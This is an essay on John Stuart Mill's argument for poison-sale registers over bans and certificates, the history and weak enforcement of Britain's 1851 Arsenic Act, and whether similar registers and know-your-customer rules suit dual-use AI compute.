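# Mill on the sale of poisons, and whether his reasoning supports registers for dual-use AI inputs

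## What Mill says about the sale of poisons

The last chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill's book on the limits of society's power over the individual, includes a long paragraph on how far a government may restrict the sale of poisons. Murderers used poisons, but so did farmers, doctors and householders, so rules that hindered murderers also hindered lawful buyers. Mill rejects a ban and a requirement for a doctor's certificate for every sale. He accepts warning labels and a register in which the seller records who bought what, and why. In discussing these measures, he sets out what the state may do before anyone has committed a crime.

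Arsenic was the poison that most worried the Victorians. Bartrip (1992), in *A "Pennurth of Arsenic for Rat Poison"*, describes a British trade that had no legal limits until 1851. Farmers dipped sheep in arsenic and steeped grain in it, doctors prescribed it for fevers and skin disease, and some country druggists reckoned they sold more than a ton a year. One magazine described a little girl asking a village grocer for tea, currants, red herrings and two ounces of arsenic. Arsenic has no colour, smell or taste, and a small dose kills. Ursula Lofthouse, whose case appears in Aspects of History's *What's My Poison*, murdered her husband Robert with a cake containing arsenic. William Farr, the chief statistician at the General Register Office, doubted that arsenic killed more rats than people, though he wrote that customers generally said they wanted it for rats.

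The recorded deaths were fewer than that remark suggests. Coroners in England and Wales recorded 540 deaths by poison for 1837 and 1838 together, 185 of them from arsenic, and Bartrip thinks most of the danger came from accidents at home and at work. Murder by poison was rare but still drove the demand for a law, and Solicitors Journal's *Arsenic and old lace* attributes much of that demand to a widespread fear of wives who poisoned their husbands.

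### The harm principle and the buyer

Mill's discussion of poisons starts from the harm principle, which governs all of *On Liberty*. It holds that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. Other people may warn a man, argue with him or plead with him for his own good, but they may not force him. Mill applies the principle only to adults in possession of their faculties, and he bases it on utility, broadly understood, rather than on abstract right.

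For Mill, harm to others is necessary to justify interference, but not sufficient. The winner of a competitive examination hurts the losers, and society rightly leaves him alone. Control can also cause worse evils than it prevents. So deaths from arsenic establish only that the state may consider acting, not what it should do.

Mill next argues that the liberty at stake is the buyer's. He considers trade a social act, so anyone who sells to the public comes within society's jurisdiction. He thinks governments should mostly leave sellers alone because competition produces cheaper and better goods, but this is an argument about results rather than liberty. A restriction raises a question of liberty when it aims to make an article difficult or impossible to get. His examples include restrictions on the sale of poisons and the Maine Law, the American prohibition of alcohol. He had attacked that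 law a chapter earlier in *On Liberty*, arguing that the state might as well forbid a man to drink wine as deliberately make it impossible for him to obtain any.

It follows that, for Mill, a shopkeeper can complain that paperwork wastes his time, but not that it violates the principle of liberty. Effects on the customer, such as a higher price, a delay or a refusal, do need to be justified. In his commentary *Mill on Liberty*, Riley (1998) reads Mill as giving each person a right to buy any product that has uses harmless to others. Riley adds the condition that producers must be able to go on making the product at a competitive cost, so that one person's purchase does not leave the next person without.

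### Acting before the crime

The sale of poisons then leads Mill to ask the wider question of how far the state may invade liberty to prevent crimes and accidents. He distinguishes the punitory function of government, which is to detect and punish crimes after they happen, from the preventive function, which is to stop crimes and accidents beforehand. Mill says nobody disputes that governments have both functions, but he thinks the preventive one is far more open to abuse, because "hardly any part of the legitimate freedom of action" of a human being could escape the charge of making some crime easier.

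He adds that people could make the charge "fairly too", and I'd-be-a-criminal suspicions are therefore not the worry.

An official can truthfully say that ready cash or a fast horse helps criminals. If that were enough to justify a restriction, few freedoms would survive.

Glod, in *Mill's Applications of the Harm Principle*, gives the warning a somewhat different basis. He argues that most actions are more likely to be harmless or useful than harmful, so stopping one because of a remote chance of harm will usually do more damage than it prevents. Mill's own argument is that preventing harm can be an excuse for restricting almost any freedom, and it would apply even where harm was more likely.

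Mill holds that an official or a passer-by may stop someone who is evidently preparing to commit a crime, and that the state could ban an article that had no use except murder. The sale of arsenic is a harder case because, in Riley's example, the buyer may be planning to kill his wife or to keep insects off his plants, and the seller does not know which.

The gardener harms nobody, which raises the question of whether the harm principle permits any burden on the gardener. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention* sets out two readings that scholars have disputed since the 1970s. On the harm-causation reading, the state may interfere only with conduct that causes harm or belongs to a type that tends to cause it. On the general-prevention reading, the state may also interfere with harmless conduct if doing so prevents harm. The paper argues that Mill did not confine interference to the immediate cause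 of a harm, but it leaves the larger dispute open.

A register of poison sales fits the general-prevention reading better than the harm-causation reading, since honest buyers give their names only so that murderers have to as well. The harm-causation reading can probably account for the register too, by treating the purchase of poison as a risky type of act, though this seems strained for a farmer buying sheep dip. Mill lists giving evidence in court among the things society may compel a person to do, and signing a poison register looks like a small duty of the same sort.

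### Mill's verdict on each measure

Mill would accept a ban on making and selling poisons if people bought or used them only to commit murder. But poisons also have innocent and useful purposes, and any restriction on murderers would also restrict everyone else. Mill makes no further argument about a ban in *On Liberty*, and he probably doesn't need one, since poisons were used to dip sheep and kill rats.

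Requiring a medical certificate was a more serious proposal. In 1841, Bartrip reports, Farr suggested that druggists should supply medicines containing poison only on prescription, and that nobody should supply arsenic for vermin at all. A *Times* leader of 1848 wanted buyers to bring a guarantee from someone such as a clergyman or a doctor. Mill objects that requiring a certificate in all cases would make it "sometimes impossible, always expensive" to get poison for legitimate uses. He objects to making every buyer get a prescription, not to prescriptions themselves, and his own scheme is easier on buyers who have one. The expense matters to him as much as the refusals. Later in the chapter, on taxing alcohol, he says that every increase of cost is a prohibition to those who cannot afford the new price. A labourer who wanted to poison rats would have had to find a doctor and pay him for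 a certificate.

Mill's argument for warning labels begins with preventing accidents. If a man is about to cross a bridge that others know to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, anyone may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, others should warn him and let him decide for himself, unless he is a child or in no state to think. A label on a bottle of poison is a warning of this kind. Mill argues that the law may require it without violating liberty, since the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the contents are poisonous.

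The seller may well wish the buyer not to know that a packet contains poison. *Free Trade in Poisons*, a note from 1847, describes a police superintendent who went in disguise to a village shop and asked for two pennyworth of arsenic. The old woman behind the counter weighed it in the scales she used for coffee. She told him she did not mark such packets "poison" because she could not write and because the word would frighten people. A rule requiring the label would have saved some lives, but it would not have hindered a murderer, who knows what he is buying.

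Mill proposes a register of sales to deal with buyers who intend murder. He uses the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's term "preappointed evidence", which means evidence that the law requires people to create at the time of an act, in case of a later dispute or crime. Signatures and witnesses serve this purpose for contracts. For poisons, the seller would record the exact time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, and the precise quality and quantity sold. He would also ask why the buyer wanted the poison and record the answer. Mill doesn't say in this passage that the seller should judge the answer or refuse anyone. The UK Parliament had already required arsenic sellers to keep a book of sales since 1851, under *An Act to regulate the Sale of Arsenic*.

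Where the buyer has no medical prescription, Mill would also let the law require a third person to be present, so that a witness could identify the buyer if there were later reason to think the poison had been used in a crime.

Mill's test is that the rules should put "no material impediment" in the way of buying the poison, but a "very considerable" one in the way of misusing it undetected. A compulsory certificate fails this test because it keeps honest people from buying. A label lets them buy but does nothing to expose a poisoner. The register is meant to meet both requirements. Anyone willing to give a name and a reason can still buy arsenic and poison someone with it, but is more likely to be caught. The register therefore prevents crime through the fear of punishment, which is presumably why Mill accepts it despite distrusting the preventive function of government.

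Mill offers no evidence that a register would deter anyone "considerably", and reasoning about liberty cannot settle that factual question. He also calls preappointed evidence the only method he can see that hinders criminals without significantly burdening other buyers. That seems too strong. According to Bartrip, some campaigners in the 1840s wanted shops to sell arsenic only when mixed with something that gave it a distinctive taste and appearance. This would have made it unsuitable for secret poisoning, but it would presumably still have worked as rat poison.

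Mill also applies the register to other articles "adapted to be instruments of crime". Riley considers the register a reasonable compromise while the buyer's intentions are unknown, and extends it to guns.

### From arsenic to computing power

Lawmakers face a similar difficulty with artificial intelligence. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer on AI legislation, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) begin their list of design choices with whether to prevent harms or respond to them, which is close to Mill's distinction between the preventive and punitory functions of government. They also warn that a measure restricting offensive capabilities may degrade beneficial ones. The same problem arises with any dual-use input, meaning something people need for legitimate purposes that can also do serious harm.

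The input that regulators discuss most is compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. It comes from specialised chips, which developers can buy or use through a cloud provider, a company that rents out machines in its data centres. A training run is the long computation that produces a model. During the run, the chips process a very large body of data and repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model.

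A FLOP, the unit for the size of a training run, is one arithmetic operation by a computer. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) puts the training of Claude 3.7, a model the company Anthropic had built by early 2025, at just under 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros) operations. Training it cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

Several proposed rules for these inputs resemble Mill's poison book. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule requires a seller to verify and record who the customer is, and sometimes to report the customer to the authorities. Banks developed the practice. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government extend it to companies that supply compute. A model registry is an official list of AI models and their developers, with required information about each. A reporting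 threshold is a set quantity, such as an amount of training compute, above which a developer or seller must tell the authorities.

In their simplest form, identity checks on buyers of compute, registries of models and reporting thresholds require buyers or developers to provide information but leave them free to go ahead. Nobody seems to have applied Mill's paragraph to these rules at length, so applying it has to start with the reasons he gave for his conclusions about arsenic. Do those reasons support such rules in place of prohibition, or do the inputs to AI differ from arsenic in ways that make the argument fail?

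## Preappointed evidence: how a register differs from a label, a licence and a ban

Mill took the idea behind the poison register from Bentham's *Rationale of Judicial Evidence*, which he had edited. Bentham wrote about the law of evidence between 1802 and 1812, starting three times and leaving three overlapping sets of papers. Around the end of 1824 he asked Mill, then eighteen, to combine them into one treatise. According to John Robson's introduction to *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XXXI* (1989), the job took up nearly all of Mill's leisure for about a year, Mill added some seventy notes of his own, and the book came out in five volumes in 1827. Robson thinks the subject had almost no place in Mill's later concerns, so it is a little surprising to find it in *On Liberty* thirty-two years later.

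Preappointed evidence is created by design, whereas most evidence at a trial exists by accident, as when a servant overhears a quarrel or a thief drops a letter. Bentham's treatment of it covers contracts, wills, court decisions and the registration of births, deaths and marriages. In *The Works, Volume VI*, he lists two uses for it, which he calls "anti-litigious" and "statistic". A marriage register can settle or prevent a dispute over an inheritance, and it also lets a government count marriages.

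Mill compares the poison register with the formalities of a contract. These give a court evidence if one party later denies the agreement or says he made it under threat. They can also deter forgery, because a forger who knows that a judge will ask for two witnesses has to find two people willing to lie for him, and may well give up. Mill expects the register to discourage murderers in the same way.

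The comparison with contracts is weaker in one respect, because neither the druggist nor the buyer needs the entry. A lender wants the borrower's signature because, as Mill describes the law, a court will not enforce the contract without it. A buyer of arsenic pays cash and leaves, and voiding the sale afterwards doesn't bring the arsenic back. The law therefore has to punish sellers who don't record sales, and Mill's passage doesn't mention a penalty. Bentham's approach to contracts may fit poisons better. He thought it generally wrong to void a contract for a missing formality, and preferred to treat the omission as a ground for suspicion. A court could likewise treat it as suspicious if the police found arsenic in a man's house and no druggist had a record of selling it to him.

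### What each entry would prove

Suppose a farmer dies, a chemist finds arsenic in the body, and the police suspect the nephew who inherits the farm. The register of poison sales that Mill proposed would help them in several ways.

The time of the sale shows whether the purchase came before or after other events. If a man fell ill on Wednesday, a nephew who bought arsenic on Tuesday looks more suspicious than one who bought it the week after the funeral. Mill asks for the exact time, and the hour could matter if the nephew says he was in another town that day.

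After a death, the police can search the names and addresses in local druggists' registers for anyone connected with the dead man, instead of relying on what shopkeepers remember. But a buyer can give a false name, and nothing in Mill's passage requires the seller to check what he is told.

The recorded quality and quantity let investigators compare the poison sold with the poison found in the body. If the druggist sold one preparation of arsenic and the chemist found another, the case against the nephew is much weaker. If the register shows that he bought two ounces for the rats in the barn, but he put down only half an ounce there, the police can ask him about the rest.

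The stated purpose is useful even if the seller doesn't believe it, because the buyer has to give it before he knows what the police will find. If the nephew said he wanted the arsenic for rats in the barn and there were none, the prosecution can show that he lied while his uncle was still alive, which suggests a plan. The entry was also useful in Mill's day because English criminal courts did not generally let the accused give sworn evidence. Mill agreed, in a letter that Robson quotes, that this rule did practical harm. The druggist's book would at least have given the jury one statement by the accused. If the buyer was honest, the jury would have seen an explanation he gave before anyone accused him.

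The third-party witness is there to stop the buyer from denying that he made the purchase, since a busy druggist may not remember a face from months ago. A buyer with a prescription needs no witness because the doctor can identify him. Mill asks only for "some third person", which could mean the shop assistant. The assistant could recognise the buyer in court but couldn't confirm that he gave his real name. A witness who knew the buyer could do both, but a stranger in the town might not know anyone to bring, and an acquaintance could refuse. Requiring a witness who can prove more therefore brings the rule closer to the medical certificate that Mill rejects.

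Even a complete entry proves only that the nephew obtained arsenic, not that he put it in his uncle's tea. Anyone in the household could have taken some from the packet. The prosecution would still need evidence of motive, opportunity and who prepared the tea. The book could also help the defence if it recorded that the housekeeper bought arsenic the same week.

### Who can refuse, and when the rule acts

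We can distinguish a register from a label, a licence and a ban by asking whether anyone can refuse an honest buyer and whether the rule acts before or after the misuse.

| Rule | Who can refuse an honest buyer? | When does it act? |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Nobody | Before an accident; it does not hinder a murderer |
| Register | Nobody, provided the buyer supplies the entries | After the misuse, by helping to identify the culprit |
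| Certificate | The doctor or other person who has to vouch for the buyer | Before |
| Licence | The official who grants it and can withdraw it | Before |
| Ban | The law refuses everyone | Before |

A register may deter, but it still counts as acting afterwards because the deterrence depends on the police and the courts. If they never consulted it, it would have no effect, whereas requiring a doctor's certificate would still keep arsenic from anyone who couldn't get one.

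The American economist Milton Friedman (1962) makes a similar distinction in *Capitalism and Freedom*, in a chapter about who may enter an occupation. Under registration, people who engage in an activity must list their names officially, and no one willing to be listed can be refused. Under certification, a government agency vouches for a person's skill, but others may do the same work without its approval. In most American states of the time, anyone could work as an accountant, but only those who had passed a test could use the title "certified public accountant". Under licensure, anyone who practises without permission faces a fine or jail.

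By Friedman's definitions, the medical certificate that Mill rejects is closer to a licence, with the doctor as the licensing authority, because a buyer cannot get arsenic without one. Despite its name, it is not certification in Friedman's sense. The nearest thing to that in the poison trade would be a druggist's diploma that customers were free to ignore.

Friedman thinks liberal principles can justify registration in some cases, such as firearms. After a shooting, the police want to know who had access to guns. They also want to keep guns from people likely to use them for crime. He suggests that registering the stores that sell firearms may help, but he doesn't propose registering buyers. With a list of gun shops, the police would know where to ask questions, but they couldn't find out who bought the gun unless the shops kept records. A list also can't keep a gun from a dangerous customer,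 because that requires a power to refuse the sale. His example of taxi drivers is closer to Mill's poison book. Each driver must display his number in the cab, so a passenger he robs at night need only remember the number.

Friedman adds that a possible justification is never enough and that someone has to weigh the advantages against the disadvantages. One disadvantage, he says, is that registration tends to grow. He calls it a first step towards a system in which everyone carries an identity card and tells the authorities his plans in advance. He also expects registration to lead to certification and then to licensure, because the people already in a trade will press for rules that keep newcomers out. This second argument applies less well to a register of poison buyers, because a farmer who dips sheep gains nothing when another farmer can't get arsenic. But druggists would gain if grocers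 had to stop selling it, so on Friedman's reasoning we should expect more pressure to license the sellers of poison than its buyers.

The economist Friedrich Hayek, a defender of free markets, accepts just that kind of licence in *The Constitution of Liberty*. The book argues that government may coerce people only by enforcing general rules. Hayek thinks it desirable that only people with certain intellectual and moral qualities sell poisons or firearms. He doesn't discuss permits for customers. He requires that everyone who meets the published requirements have a right to a licence and be able to enforce that right in an independent court. An official may not reject an applicant because, say, the district already has enough gun shops.

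Mill is also more willing to license sellers than buyers. Later in the same chapter of *On Liberty*, he supports allowing only people known or vouched for as respectable to sell alcohol for drinking on the premises, and withdrawing the licence of a house where breaches of the peace keep happening through the keeper's fault. But he opposes limiting the number of beer-houses to make drink harder to get, because he thinks this inconveniences everyone when only some people would abuse the easier access. He had objected to compulsory certificates for poison on much the same grounds.

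None of this shows that a poison register's benefits justify its burdens. Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian philosopher of the generation after Mill, comes closer to asking whether they do in *The Elements of Politics*. He discusses rules against acts that are not harmful in themselves but carry some risk of harm to others, such as the careless carriage of explosives. He argues that some of these rules impose so slight a burden compared with the evil they guard against that nobody would hesitate to adopt them. His examples include labelling poisons as poisons and keeping buyers' names and addresses. Unlike Mill, he adds the condition that experience must show the rule to be at all effective. For heavier burdens he can offer no general rule, except that a milder interference is usually preferable if it works.

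Sidgwick's version of the register omits the stated purpose and the witness that Mill's requires. It would be less trouble for the buyer and easier to cheat. Whether Mill's extra entries are worth having depends on how many more poisoners they would catch or deter and how much trouble they would give everybody else.

### A small model of deterrence

A little algebra makes these comparisons easier to follow. Suppose a person would gain G from a poisoning and would suffer a penalty F if the authorities caught and convicted him. Without a register they catch him with probability p0. With one they catch him with a higher probability, p1. His expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it, so the register raises it from p0F to p1F. If he goes ahead whenever his gain exceeds his expected penalty, then the register changes the minds of exactly those people for whom

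p0F < G < p1F.

The existing risk deters anyone who would gain less than p0F. Anyone who would gain more than p1F goes ahead despite the register, as does anyone whom no penalty deters. Murder carried the death penalty when Mill was writing, so Parliament had little room to increase F, but it could still increase the chance of detection.

The register imposes a burden c on each of N honest buyers, including their time and any embarrassment at explaining themselves, for a total of Nc. A ban deprives each of them of v, the value of having the poison rather than the next best thing, for a total of Nv.

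The numbers in this example are invented, and all gains, penalties and costs are in the same unit of value. Let F be 1,000, p0 be 0.2 and p1 be 0.5, so that the register raises the expected penalty from 200 to 500. Of twenty would-be poisoners, eight would gain less than 200, six would gain between 200 and 500, and six would gain more than 500. The register therefore reduces the number who go ahead from twelve to six. There are also 10,000 honest buyers, and for each of them arsenic is worth 40 and the register costs 1.

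The register then costs 10,000 and prevents six murders, or about 1,667 for each murder prevented. A perfect ban would prevent all twelve and cost 400,000. Replacing the register with the ban would therefore prevent six more murders at an extra cost of 65,000 each. If one murder does 5,000 of harm, the register is worth having and the ban isn't. If it does 100,000, the ban is better. In general, a perfect ban is better than the register when the misuse that the register fails to prevent does more harm than N(v − c). The case for Mill's preference for a register over a ban is therefore strongest when the poison is very useful to many people and each misuse does limited damage.

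The model can also represent Mill's objection to the medical certificate. Suppose one honest buyer in ten cannot get a certificate and loses the full 40, while the other nine each pay a doctor 5. The first group loses 40,000 and the second pays 45,000, for a total of 85,000. Even if the certificate stopped all twelve murders, preventing the six that the register would have missed would cost an extra 12,500 each, more than the 5,000 that each murder costs in this example.

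The same figures show why convictions are a poor test of a register. The police catch a fifth of twelve murderers without the register, or 2.4 on average, and half of six with it, or 3. Murders halve, but convictions hardly change. Counting the convictions that depended on an entry in a druggist's book would therefore badly underestimate the register's effect. A low count would be just as consistent with a register that nobody feared, so the number of poisonings is better evidence.

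Several things could make p1 smaller than Mill hoped. Buyers may give false names, and the police may not read the books. A poisoner may also get his arsenic from a farmer's shed or switch to a poison the law doesn't cover, in which case the register prevents the sale but not the murder. Deterrence also depends on how likely the poisoner thinks he is to be caught, which may differ from the real chance. People who poison relatives presumably don't expect anyone to suspect poison, and if they expect the doctor to record the death as cholera, they have little reason to worry about the druggist's book.

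A deeper difficulty is that the model adds up everybody's burdens, and Mill doesn't obviously do so. Suppose only a hundred people had an honest use for some poison, and a ban would put a total burden of 4,000 on them. The best policy under the model would be a ban, since it prevents twelve murders, each counted as a harm of 5,000. Mill doesn't say what should happen when the honest users are few. His test for the register, that it should be no material impediment to buyers, sounds more like a limit on each buyer's burden than on the total. He does base the whole of *On Liberty* on utility, so he may have thought the two would lead to the same result in practice, but they don't in this example.

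### Registers that are close to licences

The definition of a register looks clean as long as the buyer only has to answer questions. Real rules tend to add something.

The mildest addition to a register is a fee. Friedman says that a person may have to pay to register, and the rule is still registration because nobody can turn him down. But Mill remarks that every increase of cost is a prohibition to those who can't afford it. If arsenic is worth 3 to a labourer and the fee is 5, he goes without, even though the druggist would have served him. Mill's discussion of taxes on alcohol suggests a way to separate acceptable fees from unacceptable ones. He objects to a tax meant only to make drink harder to get, which he says differs from a ban only in degree, but he accepts one that raises revenue the state needs, since it has to tax something. On this reasoning, a fee that covers the cost of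 keeping the register would be acceptable, but one meant to reduce the number of buyers would not. A fee of 5 prices the labourer out whatever its purpose, though the state could avoid this by paying for the register out of general taxation.

A waiting period also leaves nobody with a power to refuse. Register entries raise the chance of capture, while the delay acts before the misuse by giving an angry man time to calm down, so in the model G falls while he waits. It would do little about a nephew who has been planning for months, and it would be a real nuisance to a farmer with rats in his grain today. Mill would let a bystander hold someone back from a dangerous bridge if that person were too agitated to think, but a waiting period treats every customer as though he were in that state. If officials use the delay to investigate the buyer and can then stop the sale, the rule has become a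 licence, even if the statute calls it a waiting period.

The hardest case is a register keeper who may refuse buyers he finds suspicious. By the definition used here, this is no longer a register, since a buyer who supplies every entry can still leave without the poison. The practical effect depends largely on whether the buyer can go to another shop. Shopkeepers turn customers away for many reasons, and Mill relies on the customer's freedom to buy elsewhere when he argues that governments should mostly leave sellers alone. A buyer refused by one druggist who dislikes his manner can go to another. If the law orders every druggist to refuse suspicious buyers, or if they all share a list of people to refuse, he can't get arsenic anywhere. Buyers could also be shut out without any express power to refuse. If Parliament punished druggists whose customers later turned out to be murderers, a sensible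 druggist would stop serving anyone he didn't know.

Mill's principles leave room for some refusals. Since even a private person may step in when someone is evidently preparing a crime, a druggist can refuse a customer who asks how much arsenic would kill his wife. Mill would also let the law penalise drunkenness in a man already convicted of violence while drunk. By analogy, the law could perhaps forbid druggists to sell arsenic to a convicted poisoner. Sidgwick gives the example of a law that forbids publicans to serve anyone who is clearly drunk or whom they know to be a habitual drunkard. Each refusal rests on something the person has done or is visibly doing, which a court could check afterwards. A druggist's impression that a customer is nervous is much harder to check, and the customer may be nervous only because the druggist is writing down his name.

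## How registers of arsenic and cold medicine worked in practice

From June 1851, the UK's Arsenic Act required anyone who sold arsenic over the counter, including grocers, to keep a book of sales. The only reason given in its preamble was that unrestricted sale made crime easier.

Before handing over the arsenic, the seller had to write down the date, the quantity, the buyer's name, address and occupation, and what the buyer said he wanted it for. Both then signed the entry. If the buyer could not write, the seller put "cannot write" instead. In the specimen entry at the end of the Act, John Thomas, a labourer of Elm Farm, Hendon, buys five pounds of arsenic on 1 September to steep wheat. George Wood signs as the seller and James Stone, of Grove Farm, as the witness.

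The Act mostly set up a register, but it also required sellers to refuse two kinds of buyers. They could not sell arsenic to anyone under 21, then the age of majority. They also could not sell it to someone they did not know without a witness who knew them both, so a man who knew nobody in the town could not lawfully buy arsenic there. Requiring the witness to know both buyer and seller was more than Mill would later ask.

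It also required sellers to mix each pound of arsenic with an ounce of soot or half an ounce of indigo. In a speech recorded in Hansard, the Earl of Carlisle, who took the bill through the House of Lords, said that people were mistaking white arsenic for flour or carbonate of soda, and that colouring it would also make it harder to use in food. A buyer who said that the colour would spoil the arsenic for some purpose other than farming could have it white, but only if he bought at least ten pounds. A taxidermist who wanted a few ounces of white arsenic therefore had to buy and store ten pounds. At the penny or twopence an ounce that shops charged in the 1860s, that much would have cost between 13s 4d and £1 6s 8d. Carlisle had argued against a minimum purchase eleven days before his speech, because people would leave whatever they didn't need lying about.

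The Act exempted medicines prescribed by a doctor and written wholesale orders from retailers. Magistrates could impose a penalty of up to £20 on a seller who skipped an entry, a buyer who gave false information, or a witness who signed for someone he did not know.

Parliament did not extend the law to other poisons, so a poisoner who knew a little chemistry could buy one without signing for it. When a peer asked whether the bill would stop the sale of corrosive sublimate, a compound of mercury, Lord Campbell replied, according to Hansard, that corrosive sublimate was not arsenic. Carlisle thought a list of poisons would only advertise them to murderers. He admitted that the law could not keep other poisons from people who knew enough to choose them, but thought it could keep arsenic from the ignorant.

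Carlisle's aims, as Hansard reports them, were close to the test Mill later set. He wanted rules that were easy to carry out, were hard to evade, and did not unnecessarily obstruct legitimate buyers. The Earl of Mountcashell doubted that the bill would work and preferred what he described as the French rule, under which nobody could get poison without a medical man's order. So the Lords had discussed the choice between a register and a certificate eight years before Mill published his views on it.

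### Doctors and druggists

The idea of a register predated Carlisle's involvement. Bartrip reports that in 1837 the coroner for Dorset complained that sellers did not have to record the date, time and buyer of each sale. Local Acts for Manchester and Stockport went further than the later national law by requiring two witnesses as well as an entry in a poison book. But the main campaigners for a national law were two professional bodies, and Bartrip even says they "hijacked" the issue.

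The Provincial Medical and Surgical Association, which later became the British Medical Association, took up the issue of arsenic sales in 1849. Jonathan Toogood, a Torquay practitioner, had written to its journal after a court convicted a Bridgwater woman of murdering four members of her family. The association asked Parliament to license arsenic retailers and require them to record sales in a book, insist on a witness, and mix arsenic sold in small quantities with something easy to detect in food. Bartrip allows that the association may have wanted to protect the public. Its members also stood to gain, because unqualified druggists were treating patients over the counter, and customers who came to see them as irresponsible might go to a doctor instead.

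The Pharmaceutical Society, founded in 1841, wanted examinations for druggists and a monopoly for those who passed. Its president complained in 1848 that a man who could not sign his own name might fill half his shop with butter and bacon and sell arsenic and opium from the other half. The Society sent its members 1,600 questionnaires about the arsenic trade and got 993 replies. Of the 761 who said they sold arsenic, almost all claimed they already asked who the buyer was and what he wanted it for. Members favoured a ban on retail sales by two to one, but the Society's committee thought a ban would harm legitimate trade. It concluded that the great danger was sale by unqualified people, who competed with the Society's members. The evidence that members behaved better came from the members themselves.

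Carlisle would not confine sales to the two professions, so grocers continued to sell arsenic. He presumably refused because no law yet defined who belonged to either profession, and anyone could have put up a "Chemist and Druggist" sign and carried on selling.

This largely fits Friedman's argument about licensing, since the pressure came from sellers who wanted to exclude other sellers. But the Society's interests did not always favour more control. In the late 1850s, after an apparent epidemic of criminal poisoning, the Society successfully opposed a series of bills to regulate more poisons, because it would accept general controls only as part of a law that reserved pharmacy for qualified pharmacists.

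### The clause against women

Carlisle also proposed that only adult men should be able to buy arsenic, as both professional bodies had suggested. The reason he gave the Lords was that several deplorable accidents had followed when households sent young children and female servants to fetch it.

Mill objected to the clause in a letter to the Home Secretary, Sir George Grey, on 5 May 1851 (*The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XIV*). He described it as preventing anyone but an adult man from buying less than ten pounds of arsenic, and took it as a declaration that women were likely to be murderers. He told Grey that men outnumbered women four to one in the criminal records. He argued that if the last two or three murderers had been red-haired men, Parliament might as well have rushed to keep deadly weapons from all red-haired men.

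Mill did not address accidents, which were Carlisle's stated reason. He could have replied that the age limit already dealt with children, and that a female servant was no more likely than a male one to mix up two packets.

The Act as passed says only that the buyer must be of full age. Bartrip attributes the change to "the indignant remonstrances of ladies". He also says that the Commons passed the bill exactly as it had left the Lords in March, which is hard to reconcile with Mill's complaint in May that the clause was still in it. It is unclear whether Mill's letter had any influence.

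The letter to Grey suggests that Mill had not always held the view in the poison paragraph of *On Liberty*. He told Grey that all the bill's restrictions, even if applied equally to men and women, would give up part of English freedom and treat everyone outside government "as children". By then the bill required a register, a stated purpose, the buyer's signature and sometimes a witness. Eight years later he defended very similar rules. He may have been objecting mainly to the ban on small purchases, which would have kept arsenic from most buyers if applied to everyone, and which his own scheme leaves out. But he wrote of "all the restrictions", so he may have changed his mind.

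### What the Act achieved

Nobody can say how many poisonings the Act prevented, because the statistics were poor. Courts in the United Kingdom tried 239 people for murder or attempted murder by poison between 1839 and 1849, about 22 a year. That figure doesn't separate arsenic from other poisons, and it leaves out poisoners nobody suspected. A poison register is also of little use without chemical tests for poison, and those could go wrong. From 1836 chemists had a better test for arsenic, the Marsh test, but it could give contradictory results in inexperienced hands. Even Alfred Swaine Taylor, a well-known forensic scientist, bungled a later test in a murder trial in 1859.

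The evidence on enforcement is a little better, and most of it suggests that enforcement was weak. Soon after the Act passed, a druggist in Accrington was fined £5 for selling uncoloured arsenic to a minor. But Taylor said in 1857 that he had never heard of a penalty under the Act, though he believed shopkeepers often violated it. He still thought the Act had done "some good". Others thought it had merely led poisoners and suicides to choose different substances.

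Taylor later investigated the retail trade in drugs and poisons, and in his 1864 report he called the Act "a dead letter" as far as public safety was concerned. He wrote that the better druggists no longer sold arsenic by retail, but that grocers, oilmen and village shopkeepers sold it uncoloured to anyone with a frivolous excuse. He may have changed his view because the shops' behaviour had got worse, or only because he had now looked into it more closely.

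The Act also did little to prevent accidents away from the shop counter. In Bradford in 1858, a druggist's assistant mistook arsenic for plaster of Paris and sold it to a confectioner, who used it to adulterate peppermints. About 200 people fell ill and 20 died. A register could not have prevented this, because the assistant didn't know he was selling arsenic. Colouring the arsenic when it arrived might have, but the Act required this only before a sale.

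Bartrip concludes that the Act might as well never have been passed. This may be slightly too strong, since he also says that nobody can measure how many sellers complied, and one early history of pharmacy held that criminals came to use arsenic less. Still, the Act was a poor test of Mill's idea. In terms of the deterrence model, Parliament meant to raise the chance of catching a poisoner, but it set up no effective way to check that shops kept the register, so the chance probably hardly changed.

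The Pharmacy Act of 1868 allowed only qualified pharmacists to sell a range of poisons. Self-interest, which had delayed controls on other poisons for a decade, now gave the Pharmaceutical Society a reason to pay for prosecuting unqualified sellers, who were taking its members' business. Bartrip credits the Society with supplying the enforcement that the 1851 Act had lacked. Enforcement was evidently incomplete, since the *Sanitary Record* was still complaining of "free trade in arsenic" in 1879.

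### Madeleine Smith's purchases

The most famous purchases under the Act were those of Madeleine Smith, a young woman from Glasgow who stood trial in 1857 for poisoning her lover, Emile L'Angelier. *Poisons and Poisoners*, an 1891 article in the magazine *The Hospital*, recounts the case and clearly presents her as guilty.

Smith had become engaged to another man, and L'Angelier had told a friend that he possessed documents that could stop the marriage. She bought arsenic once in February and again on 6 and 18 March. She signed her name in the seller's book and mentioned rats. L'Angelier fell ill on 19 February and never fully recovered. On the evening of 22 March he went out, came back at two in the morning in great pain, and died within hours. Doctors who examined his body found enough arsenic to leave no doubt about the cause.

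The purchases proved that Smith had obtained poison four days before he fell fatally ill, but not that she saw him that night. She had written to ask him to come on Saturday the 21st, but the letter reached him only on Sunday, and no witness saw them together. She said she had not met him for three weeks. The argument that nobody could drink so heavy a powder in cocoa without noticing it also helped her defence. The toxicologist Robert Christison later found a similar case, in which a victim had drunk the poison in hot whisky and water without noticing it.

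The jury returned "not proven", a Scottish verdict that frees the accused without declaring the charge disproved. In the magazine's opinion, the lack of evidence of a meeting saved her life.

The article doesn't give the day of Smith's February arsenic purchase. That arsenic could have caused L'Angelier's first illness only if she bought it before the 19th, which illustrates why Mill wanted the exact time of each sale recorded.

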